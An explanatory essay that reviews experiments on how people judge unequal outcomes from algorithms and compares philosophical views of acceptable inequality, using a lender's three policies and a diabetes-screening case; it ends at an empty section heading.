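Two experiments in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, Davis and Xu, 2023) suggest that people may judge fairness by how well the disadvantaged group does, rather than by the gap between groups. Researchers who ask people to set a limit on the gap assume that people judge fairness by the gap.

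They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and described a fictional school district to each participant. In the first experiment, with about 1,600 people, they gave the share of all students who passed their tests (75%, 80% or 85%), the share of low-income students who passed (65%, 70% or 75%) and the spending per student. Participants then rated the district's effectiveness, equity and efficiency, and how comfortable they would be sending a child there. In the second experiment, with about 870 people, they gave the pass rate of African American students instead of low-income students.

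People rated a district's equity 0.29 standard deviations higher when its low-income pass rate was 5 percentage points higher. Neither the overall pass rate nor the ratio between the two rates made a clear difference. A district where 85% of all students and 70% of low-income students passed therefore seemed about as equitable as one with rates of 75% and 70%, although the gap was three times as wide. By that standard, lowering other students' pass rates to narrow the gap would not make a district more equitable. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but the effect was smaller.

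This effect also differed by party. The same 5-point improvement for low-income students raised equity ratings by 0.35 standard deviations among Democrats and about 0.12 among Republicans.

Meier and colleagues also looked for signs that people traded effectiveness against equity. The researchers reasoned that, if so, a higher score for disadvantaged students should matter less when the overall score was already high. They found no such pattern in either experiment and concluded that the public values both and is unwilling to trade one for the other.

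That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Someone who always treats a point on one score as worth a fixed number of points on the other is trading them off, but would show no such pattern. The comfort ratings imply a rate of exchange. Each 5-point rise in the overall pass rate raised comfort by 0.32 on a five-point scale, and each 5-point rise in the low-income pass rate raised it by 0.21. By those figures, raising the overall rate by 5 points would offset a fall of nearly 8 points among low-income students. The participants may never have made that calculation. Each of them rated a single district and had nothing to give up, so the experiments are better evidence of what people notice than of what they would sacrifice.

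### How the question shapes the answer

Koenecke and colleagues also asked the same respondents whether they would rather recruit one Spanish-speaking applicant for food aid or several English-speaking ones. This time, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the public puts efficiency first.

The two questions involved different trade-offs. In the version of the single choice with the steeper trade-off, people chose between one Spanish speaker and six English speakers. In the budget question, moving the whole budget to Spanish ads gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers a day, or about one for three. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however, because a majority also chose the English speakers when the single choice was one against three.

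Koenecke and colleagues argue that a single choice between one person and several doesn't let respondents express preferences about the make-up of the whole group. If respondents gave each applicant a fixed value, they would always want either as many applicants as possible or as many Spanish speakers as possible. Many instead chose something in between, which makes sense if they cared about the group's make-up. This is a good reason to prefer the menu for budget decisions, though it doesn't make the menu neutral.

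The food-aid survey told respondents that 23% of people in poverty in San Diego spoke Spanish, and the court polls described a city that was half Black and half white. These figures looked like the right answers, and many respondents chose the option that matched them. They may have believed in proportional shares, or they may have had no firm view and used the figure as a cue. Leaving out the population figure or offering a different range of options could help distinguish these explanations.

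Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describe an interactive tool in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. People use it to move an algorithm's risk cut-offs and watch competing fairness measures change. For instance, someone who saw a gap in precision appear as they brought the miss rates closer together might stop before the miss rates were equal. The researchers plan to study which settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design influences their views. They do not appear to have published results yet.

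Showing participants the trade-off would correct one weakness of the credit study, in which strict limits had no downside, but participants would still have no personal stake. In the food-aid survey, respondents were dividing a charity's advertising budget, and none of them stood to lose anything. The same people were much less generous when asked about affirmative action in the workplace, which only 12% of the Republicans and 56% of the Democrats supported. Koenecke and colleagues mention the difference in personal stakes as one possible reason, along with the questions' wording and the non-profit's ownership of the money. They also warn that respondents may have picked answers they thought the researchers would like, or sided with the smaller group because it was the underdog.

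### Who gives the answers

Few participants in these studies were subject to the decisions they judged. The food-aid survey included some people who had received food aid and some Hispanic Spanish speakers, and their answers closely resembled everyone else's. Answers differed far more between the two political parties. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the survey was only in English, so it left out the people Spanish ads are most useful for reaching. It also excluded anyone who identified with neither party.

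GetCalFresh nevertheless acted on the research and shifted its advertising budget towards parity. The survey reasonably supports that decision because respondents considered the same choice the service faced, with real costs. It would be much weaker support for a limit on gaps in lending or bail, where the downsides are different and fall on different people.

The court polls' samples matched the US population on three characteristics, which is useful if taxpayers should decide. But neither poll set out to recruit people with court dates, even though 20 fewer appearances could put 20 more of them at risk of arrest. With around 140 respondents, each poll would have included only a handful of these people by chance.

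In the credit study, 14 of the 30 people recruited had applied for a loan. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would have rated them, because earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour. This made the answers more impartial, but it also meant the limits came from people who did not know whether they would be turned down.

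## What makes people accept or reject an unequal outcome?

Real applicants, unlike the participants in the Glasgow credit study, learn what the model decided about them, and a refusal changes how fair they think the algorithm is. Their view can also depend on what seems to have caused a gap, which group it favours, who made the decision and whether they expect their own chances to improve. Researchers have tested most of these influences in studies of algorithms. The main evidence on luck and merit, and on changes over time, comes from research on income inequality, so applying it to algorithms is an inference.

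### Winning and losing

For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Master qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates by group. In one version, the rates were nearly equal. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white workers to 14.1% for workers in the "other" racial category. Each worker was then told whether they had passed. The researchers had chosen these results at random, which they explained afterwards.

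On a seven-point scale, workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.03 points lower than workers who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the ratings by only 0.40 points. Workers who passed under the biased algorithm therefore tended to give it a fairness rating about 0.6 points higher than the unbiased algorithm received from workers who failed.

Self-interest may not be the only reason that failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm. Nearly three-quarters of the workers had expected to pass, so a fail may have looked to them like a mistake, which is a sensible reason to doubt an algorithm. But failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail. The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 is less secure because it depends on the error rates the researchers chose. A table with wider gaps between those rates might have had a larger effect.

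People who think an algorithm is unfair may keep using it. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) had participants play small-business owners applying to a bank for loans. Participants started with 600 coins and could apply up to ten times, paying 50 coins per application and receiving 100 if the bank's AI model approved it. Before each application, they could spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score, which worked 44% of the time in the first experiment. One version of the model treated two groups of applicants alike, while the other approved one group 20 percentage points more often at every credit score. After each round, participants saw how the model had treated applicants from both groups.

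That gap costs an applicant in the less favoured group an average of 20 coins per application. Yet it made no detectable difference to how long participants kept applying or how much they tried to improve their scores, in three experiments with about 1,500 people in total. The result was the same when the model favoured one gender and participants kept their own gender. However, participants rated the model as less fair when it disadvantaged their group, especially if low scores were harder to raise than high ones. A lender that measured acceptance by repeat applications would have missed this objection.

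### Explanations, appeals and human review

According to theories of procedural justice, people care about how a decision is made as well as what they get from it. Wang and colleagues cite a list of rules for fair hiring that includes consistency, feedback, two-way communication and an opportunity for reconsideration. If a good procedure makes people more willing to accept a bad result, a lender might get them to tolerate a gap in outcomes without narrowing it.

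The Mechanical Turk experiment tested part of this idea by telling some workers that the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked and how accurate it was, and telling others that it published nothing. The descriptions also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions case by case. None of these differences had a clear effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings.

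For an undisclosed, rule-based algorithm with no staff review, unequal error rates lowered ratings by 1.07 points if an outside company had built it, but by only about 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. Publishing details about the algorithm made the drop about half a point larger. This second result could be due to chance, since the researchers tested ten such combinations and the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 0.9 points. Still, publishing details could make people think the organisation knew about the gap and left it alone.

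Wang and colleagues did not offer workers an explanation of their result or a chance to appeal. Yurrita and colleagues studied both in a 2023 experiment on loan decisions, which Gemalmaz and Yin summarise. Explanations and the chance to contest a decision clearly affected how fair participants considered it, but human oversight had little effect, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The kind of explanation may matter less than the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment that compared five styles of explanation, including similar past cases and the findings of an audit. Explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but people's fairness ratings depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style. None of the three experiments tested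 whether it helps to have a say before the decision, which researchers call voice. Even if an appeal makes a refusal easier to accept, people may still object that the algorithm refuses their group more often.

### What seems to have caused the gap

People with nothing to win or lose also accept some gaps more readily than others. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to imagine a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. Each question could give the accuracy of a model trained only on Race A and of another trained only on Race B, along with the relative amounts of training data. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final models, each trained on both races. In one example, the separate models were right 88% and 78% of the time, which gave these options:

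| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both races match the better separate model | 88% | 88% |
| Both races match the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each race matches its own separate model | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions combined seven patterns of accuracy with four patterns of data. The separate models could be equally accurate, differ by 10 points in either direction, or have no stated accuracy. The two races could have equal amounts of data, Race A could have 3 or 20 times as much, or the amounts could be unstated.

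When the separate models did equally well, participants preferred a final model that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed, participants rated the unequal final model highest on average. Its lead over the model that averaged the two was statistically significant, but there was weaker evidence that participants preferred it to the model that matched the better group.

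This preference is surprising because, in the example, 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B than 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, and no worse for Race A. Levelling down at least achieves equality, but here participants rated an inequality that benefits nobody as fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' accuracy as a starting point and judged the final model against it. Some may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B. Participants were rating fairness, not choosing a model, so they might still have wanted the hospital to use the more accurate one.

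The amount of training data gave a clue to why accuracy differed between the races. When Race A had more data and a more accurate separate model, the ratings of the three final models did not differ significantly. When Race A had more data but a less accurate separate model, participants rated the unequal final model significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that people are less comfortable with a gap that could come from uneven data collection than with one that suggests cancer is harder to detect in one group.

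Another possible explanation is that participants assumed the race with less data was a minority, in which case the gap they accepted most readily favoured the minority. The survey never stated the cause of any gap, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The sample was also unusual, which makes it weak evidence of what patients would accept. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers excluded 109 of the remaining 194 for finishing in under nine minutes, giving nearly the same rating throughout or answering repeated questions inconsistently. Those checks remove careless answers, but they could also remove people who had no settled view or thought the three models were about equally fair. Most of the 85 who remained had a technical background, and 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or higher out of 7.

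### Luck and merit

Economists have studied how the perceived cause of an inequality affects whether people accept it, using real money and much larger samples, though not algorithms. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, paired online workers who had done the same task and assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. They asked 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, each responsible for one pair, whether to move any of the money. Some of these "spectators" were told that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. A third group was also told that a lottery had picked the winner, but each dollar they gave to the loser cost the winner two.

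| Share of spectators who split the money equally | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Winner picked by lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Winner more productive | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Winner picked by lottery, costly transfer | 58.1% | 76.0% |

The source of the inequality made a large difference in both countries, but the cost of reducing it made almost none, even though an equal split in the third group left the workers with $4 in total instead of $6. In the food-aid survey, by contrast, Republicans were more likely to put efficiency first when Spanish-speaking applicants cost more to reach. Two dollars is a small loss compared with a family's food aid, so the experiment doesn't show that people would ignore the cost of closing a gap in lending or medical care.

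Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness were. About 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians accepted inequality due to productivity but not inequality due to luck. The countries differed more on the other two views. About 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians accepted both kinds of inequality, while 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians accepted neither. In both countries, conservatives left more inequality in place than other people did, but the difference between the countries was larger than the political difference within either.

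Almås and Norwegian colleagues later extended the research to 65,000 people in 60 countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that people on average accepted inequality from work more readily than inequality from chance, and that the cost of redistribution again mattered much less than the source of the inequality. But in China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains that came from luck.

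This is hard to apply to a lending algorithm because the spectators knew what caused the inequality, while people often disagree about what caused a gap in approvals. Suppose the second group's approval rate is lower because its members have less in savings. One person may attribute the lower savings to different choices, and another to the bad luck of being born into poorer families. They could then disagree about whether the 8-point gap is acceptable, even if both think that merit justifies inequality and luck does not.

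The experiments also concern individual merit. In the productivity version, the worker who got nothing had personally produced less. A lending algorithm, however, can turn down a reliable borrower because people with similar records have defaulted, and it isn't clear whether the spectators would have seen that as a difference in merit.

### Which group the gap favours

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people in the US about algorithms that recommend whom to interview for a job or whom to release on bail. Some participants read about a "discriminatory" algorithm, which favoured historically privileged groups when people were otherwise similar. Others read about an "affirmative" one, which favoured historically marginalised groups, or a "fair" one, which treated everyone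 equally regardless of group. The descriptions did not use these labels. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

Participants rated the fair algorithm highest in both settings. In hiring, they considered the affirmative algorithm fairer than the discriminatory one but less fair than the control. In bail decisions, they rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about equally badly. The researchers had chosen bail partly because defendants, unlike job applicants, do not compete for places. Concern for people who lose a place therefore can't be the only reason people object to favouring marginalised groups, though some participants may have been thinking of public safety when they judged the bail decisions.

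More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more in hiring, but there was no clear political difference for bail decisions. For bail, white participants rated the algorithm as less fair than other participants did, but there was no clear racial difference for hiring.

Lima and colleagues attribute these disagreements to different beliefs about who is marginalised. The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own. When asked, 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities in both experiments, and white participants were less likely to do so in the bail experiment. These differences fit the explanation, but they don't show that changing someone's beliefs would change their view of the algorithm.

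The researchers tried to influence those views. Some participants first read two paragraphs about how hiring or bail decisions had long disadvantaged certain groups, but this had no detectable effect on their ratings of any algorithm. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited these participants a week after the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. In the bail experiment, they recruited everyone at the same time and again found no detectable effect. Two paragraphs may be too little to change a political belief.

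The fair algorithm was popular with both liberals and conservatives, but this doesn't mean they support parity, because treating similar people equally can still leave a disparity like the lender's 8-point gap. Participants also weren't told how large an advantage the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms gave, so the experiments can't show whether people would accept, say, a 5-point advantage for a marginalised group but not for a privileged one.

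### When an algorithm discriminates

People may also judge the same discrimination differently when an algorithm is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of discrimination against women in hiring. In the first, based on Amazon's recruitment system, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women.

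Across the studies, people attributed less prejudice to the algorithm and felt less outrage at what it did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Even Norwegian technology workers felt less outrage, including those who reported knowing more about AI. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm rather than their staff reduced gender inequality.

Bigman and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people are angrier at discrimination when they think it is motivated by prejudice, and that they doubt software can be prejudiced. In line with this, participants were more outraged when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm.

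Later work casts doubt on this explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. The poster concerns perceived motives, so people could still be less outraged at algorithms for some other reason, but we can no longer safely assume that they see algorithms as free of prejudice.

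*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that discrimination increased how much participants blamed an AI system's developer and user, but did not have the same effect on blame for the system itself. The paper also cites evidence that people are more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm makes an unfair decision. An 8-point gap might therefore draw fewer complaints if it came from a lender's model than from its loan officers, particularly if applicants don't connect the model with anyone who built or chose it. How much larger a gap people would accept from a model is unknown, because these experiments didn't vary the size of the discrimination.

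### Waiting for one's turn

Almost all these experiments recorded a reaction at a single moment, but tolerance can change as people wait. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, named one such pattern the tunnel effect. Durongkaveroj (2018), in *Tolerance for Inequality*, explains the analogy behind the name. Drivers are stuck in a two-lane tunnel when the cars in the right lane start to move. Drivers in the left lane feel better at first because they expect to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they become frustrated, decide that someone is cheating them and want to do something about it.

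The same reasoning suggests that people who fall behind during economic growth may tolerate rising inequality while they expect to benefit later. Their patience can hide a growing problem, because the more inequality they tolerate at first, the more sharply they can turn against it if those benefits don't come. Durongkaveroj adds that they are likely to lose patience sooner if they have been disappointed before or keep seeing the same people benefit.

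The effect depends on whether people left behind can see others' success as a sign that they may succeed too. Hirschman expected it to be weak where language, ethnicity or religion divides a society, because a group that falls behind may suspect from the start that others are gaining at its expense. If he is right, people should be less patient with gaps between racial groups, which algorithm auditors often look for, than with gaps between, say, new and established customers.

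Evidence from income inequality partly supports the theory. In a 1996 Russian survey reviewed by Durongkaveroj, almost 50% of people who expected their welfare to rise over the next year wanted the government to restrict the incomes of the rich, compared with 84.5% of those who expected it to fall. This could reflect self-interest as much as hope, since people who expect to become richer have less to gain from redistribution. In a study of more than 30,000 people in China, higher inequality was associated with greater life satisfaction in the countryside but not in cities, possibly because rural people expected to benefit from urbanisation. In most comparisons between countries, however, people are less satisfied where inequality is higher. There is also much less evidence about the turn to anger than about the hopeful stage.

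No experiment here tests the full tunnel effect on an algorithm, but the loan game comes closest. In an earlier study by Gemalmaz and Yin, applicants could not improve their scores, and a model's bias for or against their own group affected their willingness to keep using it. This effect disappeared in the later experiments, where applicants could try to improve. The hope of a better result may have kept them using the model, but a comparison between separate studies can't establish this. Ten rounds of a game are also too few to show what happens when such hopes go unmet for several years.

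People may also get used to inequality. In *Income Inequality and Social Preferences for Redistribution and Compensation Differentials*, Kerr used international surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1999 that asked what people in various jobs should earn. When inequality in a country grew by one standard deviation, the ratio of doctors' pay to unskilled factory workers' pay that people proposed grew by 0.25 standard deviations.

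The surveys also asked what people thought these jobs actually paid. People who perceived a 1% larger pay ratio proposed a ratio about 0.6% larger. At that rate, if people came to believe the ratio had doubled, the ratio they considered right would rise by about half. They would accept a wider gap than before but be further from thinking the actual gap was right. The 0.6 figure may overstate how far opinions adapt, because Kerr controlled for differences between countries and years but not between individuals. Someone who guesses a high figure for what doctors earn may also name a high figure for what they should earn.

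As inequality grew, people became more concerned about income differences, and their support for government redistribution rose by about 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of growth in inequality. In US data, this support grew about as much among the rich as among the poor. If attitudes to algorithms follow the same pattern, a regulator's tolerance limit based on regular surveys could loosen as disparities grew, even while more people wanted something done about them.

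## Which inequalities do moral philosophers find acceptable?

If people's idea of a fair gap shifts with the inequality around them, their acceptance of a gap is weak evidence that it is acceptable. Moral philosophers look for reasons that hold regardless of what people are used to. They disagree partly because some care about the size of a gap, some about its cause, and some only about how the worse-off group fares.

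Suppose a lender has three possible policies for two groups of equal size. The figures are the average benefit to a member of each group.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 80 | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| Wide | 110 | 55 | 165 | 55 |

Parfit (1995) used figures like these in *Equality or Priority?* to compare moral views. Each extra point is an equal benefit, however well off the person who gets it, unlike an extra dollar, which usually does more for a poor person. Parfit also assumed that nobody deserved more than anyone else. On that assumption, a utilitarian, who cares only about the total, would choose the wide policy.

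### Equality for its own sake

A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would choose the equal policy, even though both groups would do better under either of the others. Few philosophers hold this view. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value total benefit, so they must decide how much of it to give up for equality. Parfit asks them to compare a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and half are at a lower level. If the lower level is anywhere from 120 to 150, he suggests, they may find it hard to say which world is better. They would then be unsure about every gap from 50 to 80 points, and Parfit thinks they have "no principled way" to settle the matter.

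Suppose a pluralist scores each policy by

total benefit − w × gap

where w is the weight on the gap. The wide policy scores highest if w is below about 0.71, the middle policy if w is between 0.71 and 2, and the equal policy if w is above 2. Something changes at w = 1. Above that value, taking a point from the better-off group and giving it to nobody raises the score, because the total falls by one point and the penalty falls by more. The pluralist would then recommend levelling down.

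### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's objection applies to anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, however little weight they give it. They must accept that removing inequality is an improvement in at least one way. Suppose the lender uses the middle policy and a disaster then cuts both groups to 50. On their view, the disaster is good in one way, even though everyone has lost. Many people find that impossible to believe. A pluralist can answer that the losses outweigh the gain in equality, so the disaster is still bad overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better.

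The best-known reply is by Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Temkin thinks the Slogan is false. In one example, the saints fare equally well in two afterlives, but in the second the sinners fare better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet many people would think it worse. If a situation can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, inequality could be one of those respects. Temkin accepts the consequence that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where half the people are, but he would not blind anyone, because he thinks equality is only one of the things that matter.

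Others have tried to defend the objection. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can all be explained by what is good or bad for people, whereas equality of outcome cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the objection doesn't need the Slogan and can rest on a narrower claim about how ideals tie value to individuals. Temkin's saints and sinners show that the objection is less decisive than it looks. But his positive case for equality relies on the intuition that undeserved disadvantage is unfair, and gives people who lack that intuition little reason to change their minds. The dispute also has limited practical effect, because a pluralist whose w is below 1 would never recommend levelling down, despite seeing something good in it.

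Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by giving up the claim that inequality is bad in itself. On what Parfit calls the Deontic view, inequality is unjust only when someone has done wrong in producing or maintaining it. A Deontic egalitarian can say that people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others lowered to theirs. This view suits algorithms because a lender chooses its policy, whereas nobody chooses how natural talents are distributed. It also makes the impossibility results morally relevant, since a Deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in an inequality that nobody can do anything about. This excuse is limited, because a lender that cannot close every gap can usually still choose which ones to leave open.

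### A test case: screening for diabetes

In the same paper as the first poll about rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a medical decision that tests these views. They used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Screening takes time and money, and earlier research suggests it is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5%. If doctors use that cut-off for everyone, they miss 1.7% of diabetes cases among White patients and under 0.1% among Asian patients.

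Doctors could equalise the miss rates at 0.7% by screening White patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients with a risk above 2.5%. If a screening costs one unit, a break-even risk of 1.5% implies that finding a case of diabetes is worth about 67 units. A White patient with a 1% risk would then get a screening with an expected benefit of two-thirds of a unit, while an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss one with an expected benefit of one and a third units, so each would have an expected loss of a third of a unit.

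Whether this is levelling down depends on the measure. The White miss rate falls by a full point, so on that measure White patients gain and Asian patients lose. In expected benefit, both groups lose, and so does every patient whose decision changes. Some White patients would be glad that the lower cut-off caught their diabetes. But someone who thinks missed cases matter more than the 1.5% cut-off implies should lower the cut-off for both groups instead of raising it for Asian patients.

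A strict egalitarian about miss rates would equalise them anyway. A pluralist could see some value in equalising them but would probably keep the 1.5% cut-off, and Parfit would see no value in it. The cut-off would also satisfy a 5-point tolerance limit, since the gap in miss rates is only about 1.6 points.

Other familiar fairness rules do similar harm here. With the common cut-off, doctors would screen 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise those rates, but would require cut-offs of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, with much the same losses. If the model left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of White patients would get one that was not worthwhile.

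Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down by default. A developer who wants equal miss rates with the least loss of accuracy will change the decisions the model is least sure of, in both groups. They imagine a model that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first flags more borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers. Once further flags would cause too many false alarms, the developer can only narrow the gap by no longer flagging some borderline white patients. More cancers among white patients then go undetected, with no benefit to Black patients.

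Mittelstadt and colleagues tested sample code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that it achieved parity partly by raising the disadvantaged group and partly by lowering the advantaged one. They concede that these tests alone don't show whether the losses were avoidable. They cite clearer evidence from Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed the gap but made the model miss more cases in every group. A developer who reports only the gap would hide these losses, so auditors also need each group's own rate.

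### How the worse-off group fares

Under the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. By this standard, the lender should choose the middle policy, which gives the second group 60 points instead of 50 or 55. The 20-point gap is acceptable because closing it would leave that group with 10 fewer points.

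The principle sets no maximum gap. If the wide policy gave the second group 61 points instead of 55, Rawls's principle would favour it, accepting a 49-point gap so that the second group could gain one point. But Rawls also limits inequality by ranking fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* A lender could not use the second group's 60 points to excuse a gap that came from denying that group's members a fair chance to qualify.

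Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian likewise helps people because they are badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off, so on this view levelling down is not an improvement in any respect.

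The size of the gap a prioritarian tolerates depends on how much priority they give the worse off. Moving from the middle policy to the wide one gives the first group 30 points and takes 5 from the second. A prioritarian would refuse only if a point for the second group counted more than six times as much as a point for the first. Parfit's view doesn't specify the weight, so a prioritarian has to rely on judgement, as a pluralist egalitarian does.

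Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi retell his example of ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when there are only forty units. If everyone received four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. The difference principle gives little guidance, since the worst-off person dies either way. A lottery for the eight five-unit shares would give everyone an equal chance of survival.

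Whether the lender's policies are acceptable depends entirely on how many points are "enough". If 52 points are enough, the middle and wide policies are both acceptable, and the difference between gaps of 20 and 55 points doesn't matter. If the minimum is 58, only the middle policy is acceptable, and if it is 70, none of them are. Critics of Frankfurt's view object that it ignores inequalities above the minimum and relies heavily on a minimum that is hard to locate. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) uses minimums to rate how people are doing, without assuming that justice consists only of meeting them. A regulator could use a minimum in the same way.

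### Where the gap came from

Luck egalitarians, unlike holders of the views discussed so far, consider why the second group gets less. Temkin, a luck egalitarian, objects when people are worse off than others "through no fault or choice of their own". In *Does the End Justify the Means?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023) contrast being born into a rich family, which is luck, with taking a gamble with known risks, whose results a luck egalitarian can accept. A luck egalitarian could therefore accept the wide policy's 55-point gap if it came entirely from free and informed choices, but would consider the middle policy's whole 20-point gap unfair if it came from luck.

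Weerts and colleagues build on a scheme that separates three sources of unequal outcomes. Circumstances can keep people from developing their potential, data can misrepresent what they have achieved, and a model can add further distortions. For example, women seeking loans might be more likely to be in difficult circumstances, such as being single parents with unpredictable expenses. The data can also be faulty. If bank clerks forgive late payments by men more readily, the records will show more late payments by women. Correcting the records would fix the data but leave the difference in circumstances.

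The hardest part of applying luck egalitarianism is deciding whether something like low savings counts as a choice, and an algorithm's records seldom contain enough information to decide. A lender can therefore use the view to work out what to investigate, but two luck egalitarians with the same data could set very different limits.

In Robert Nozick's libertarian theory, whether an inequality is acceptable also depends on its causes, but almost any inequality could be acceptable. Nozick denied that most goods are available to be distributed, because particular people already have a claim to them. If a lender came by its money fairly and its customers agree to its terms, he would probably see no injustice in any of the three policies.

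### Whether the gap marks a group as inferior

Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, want people to be able to live together as equals, and they judge a gap by how it affects that relationship. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer that rejects left-handed applicants. The policy is arbitrary, but left-handed people can find work elsewhere and nobody thinks less of them. If handedness decided who got jobs, homes and loans everywhere, left-handedness would become a mark of low status. Race and gender have worked that way in many societies, so a 20-point gap between racial groups is more serious than the same gap between left-handed and right-handed borrowers.

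The chapter also describes a wrong that benefit figures may not show. A decision can demean a group by treating its members as lesser people, even if the decision-maker doesn't believe they are. The Bulgarian company that hung its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district supplied the same electricity there as elsewhere, but it insulted the residents, largely by treating the whole neighbourhood as likely thieves. The same complaint could be made against a lender that used the equal policy but required only the second group to bring a guarantor, even with a gap of zero.

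*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) explains why some theorists, following Iris Marion Young, resist putting respect into a table like the lender's. They hold that respect exists in how people treat one another, so it can't be divided into shares. The philosopher Nancy Fraser treats distribution and recognition as two dimensions of justice, so her approach would mean checking both the figures and how people are treated. The relational view can explain why a small gap matters, but its main weakness is that it would be hard to derive a numerical limit from it, such as 5 or 10 points.

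| View | Choice among the three policies | What the view limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Equal | Size of the gap |
| Difference principle | Middle | Losses to the worst-off group |
| Priority | Middle if the weight is above 6, otherwise wide | Losses to the worse off, by weight |
| Sufficiency, with 52 points as enough | Middle or wide | Shortfalls below the minimum |
| Luck egalitarianism | Depends on the source of the gap | Cause |
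| Relational equality | Depends on how the groups stand in society | Damage to a group's standing |

A tolerance limit on the gap can express only the first of these views, in a relaxed form. With a limit of 20 points, the lender could use either the equal or the middle policy. Even the strictest limit would allow the equal policy, which is the worst of the three for both groups.

### Turning a theory into a criterion

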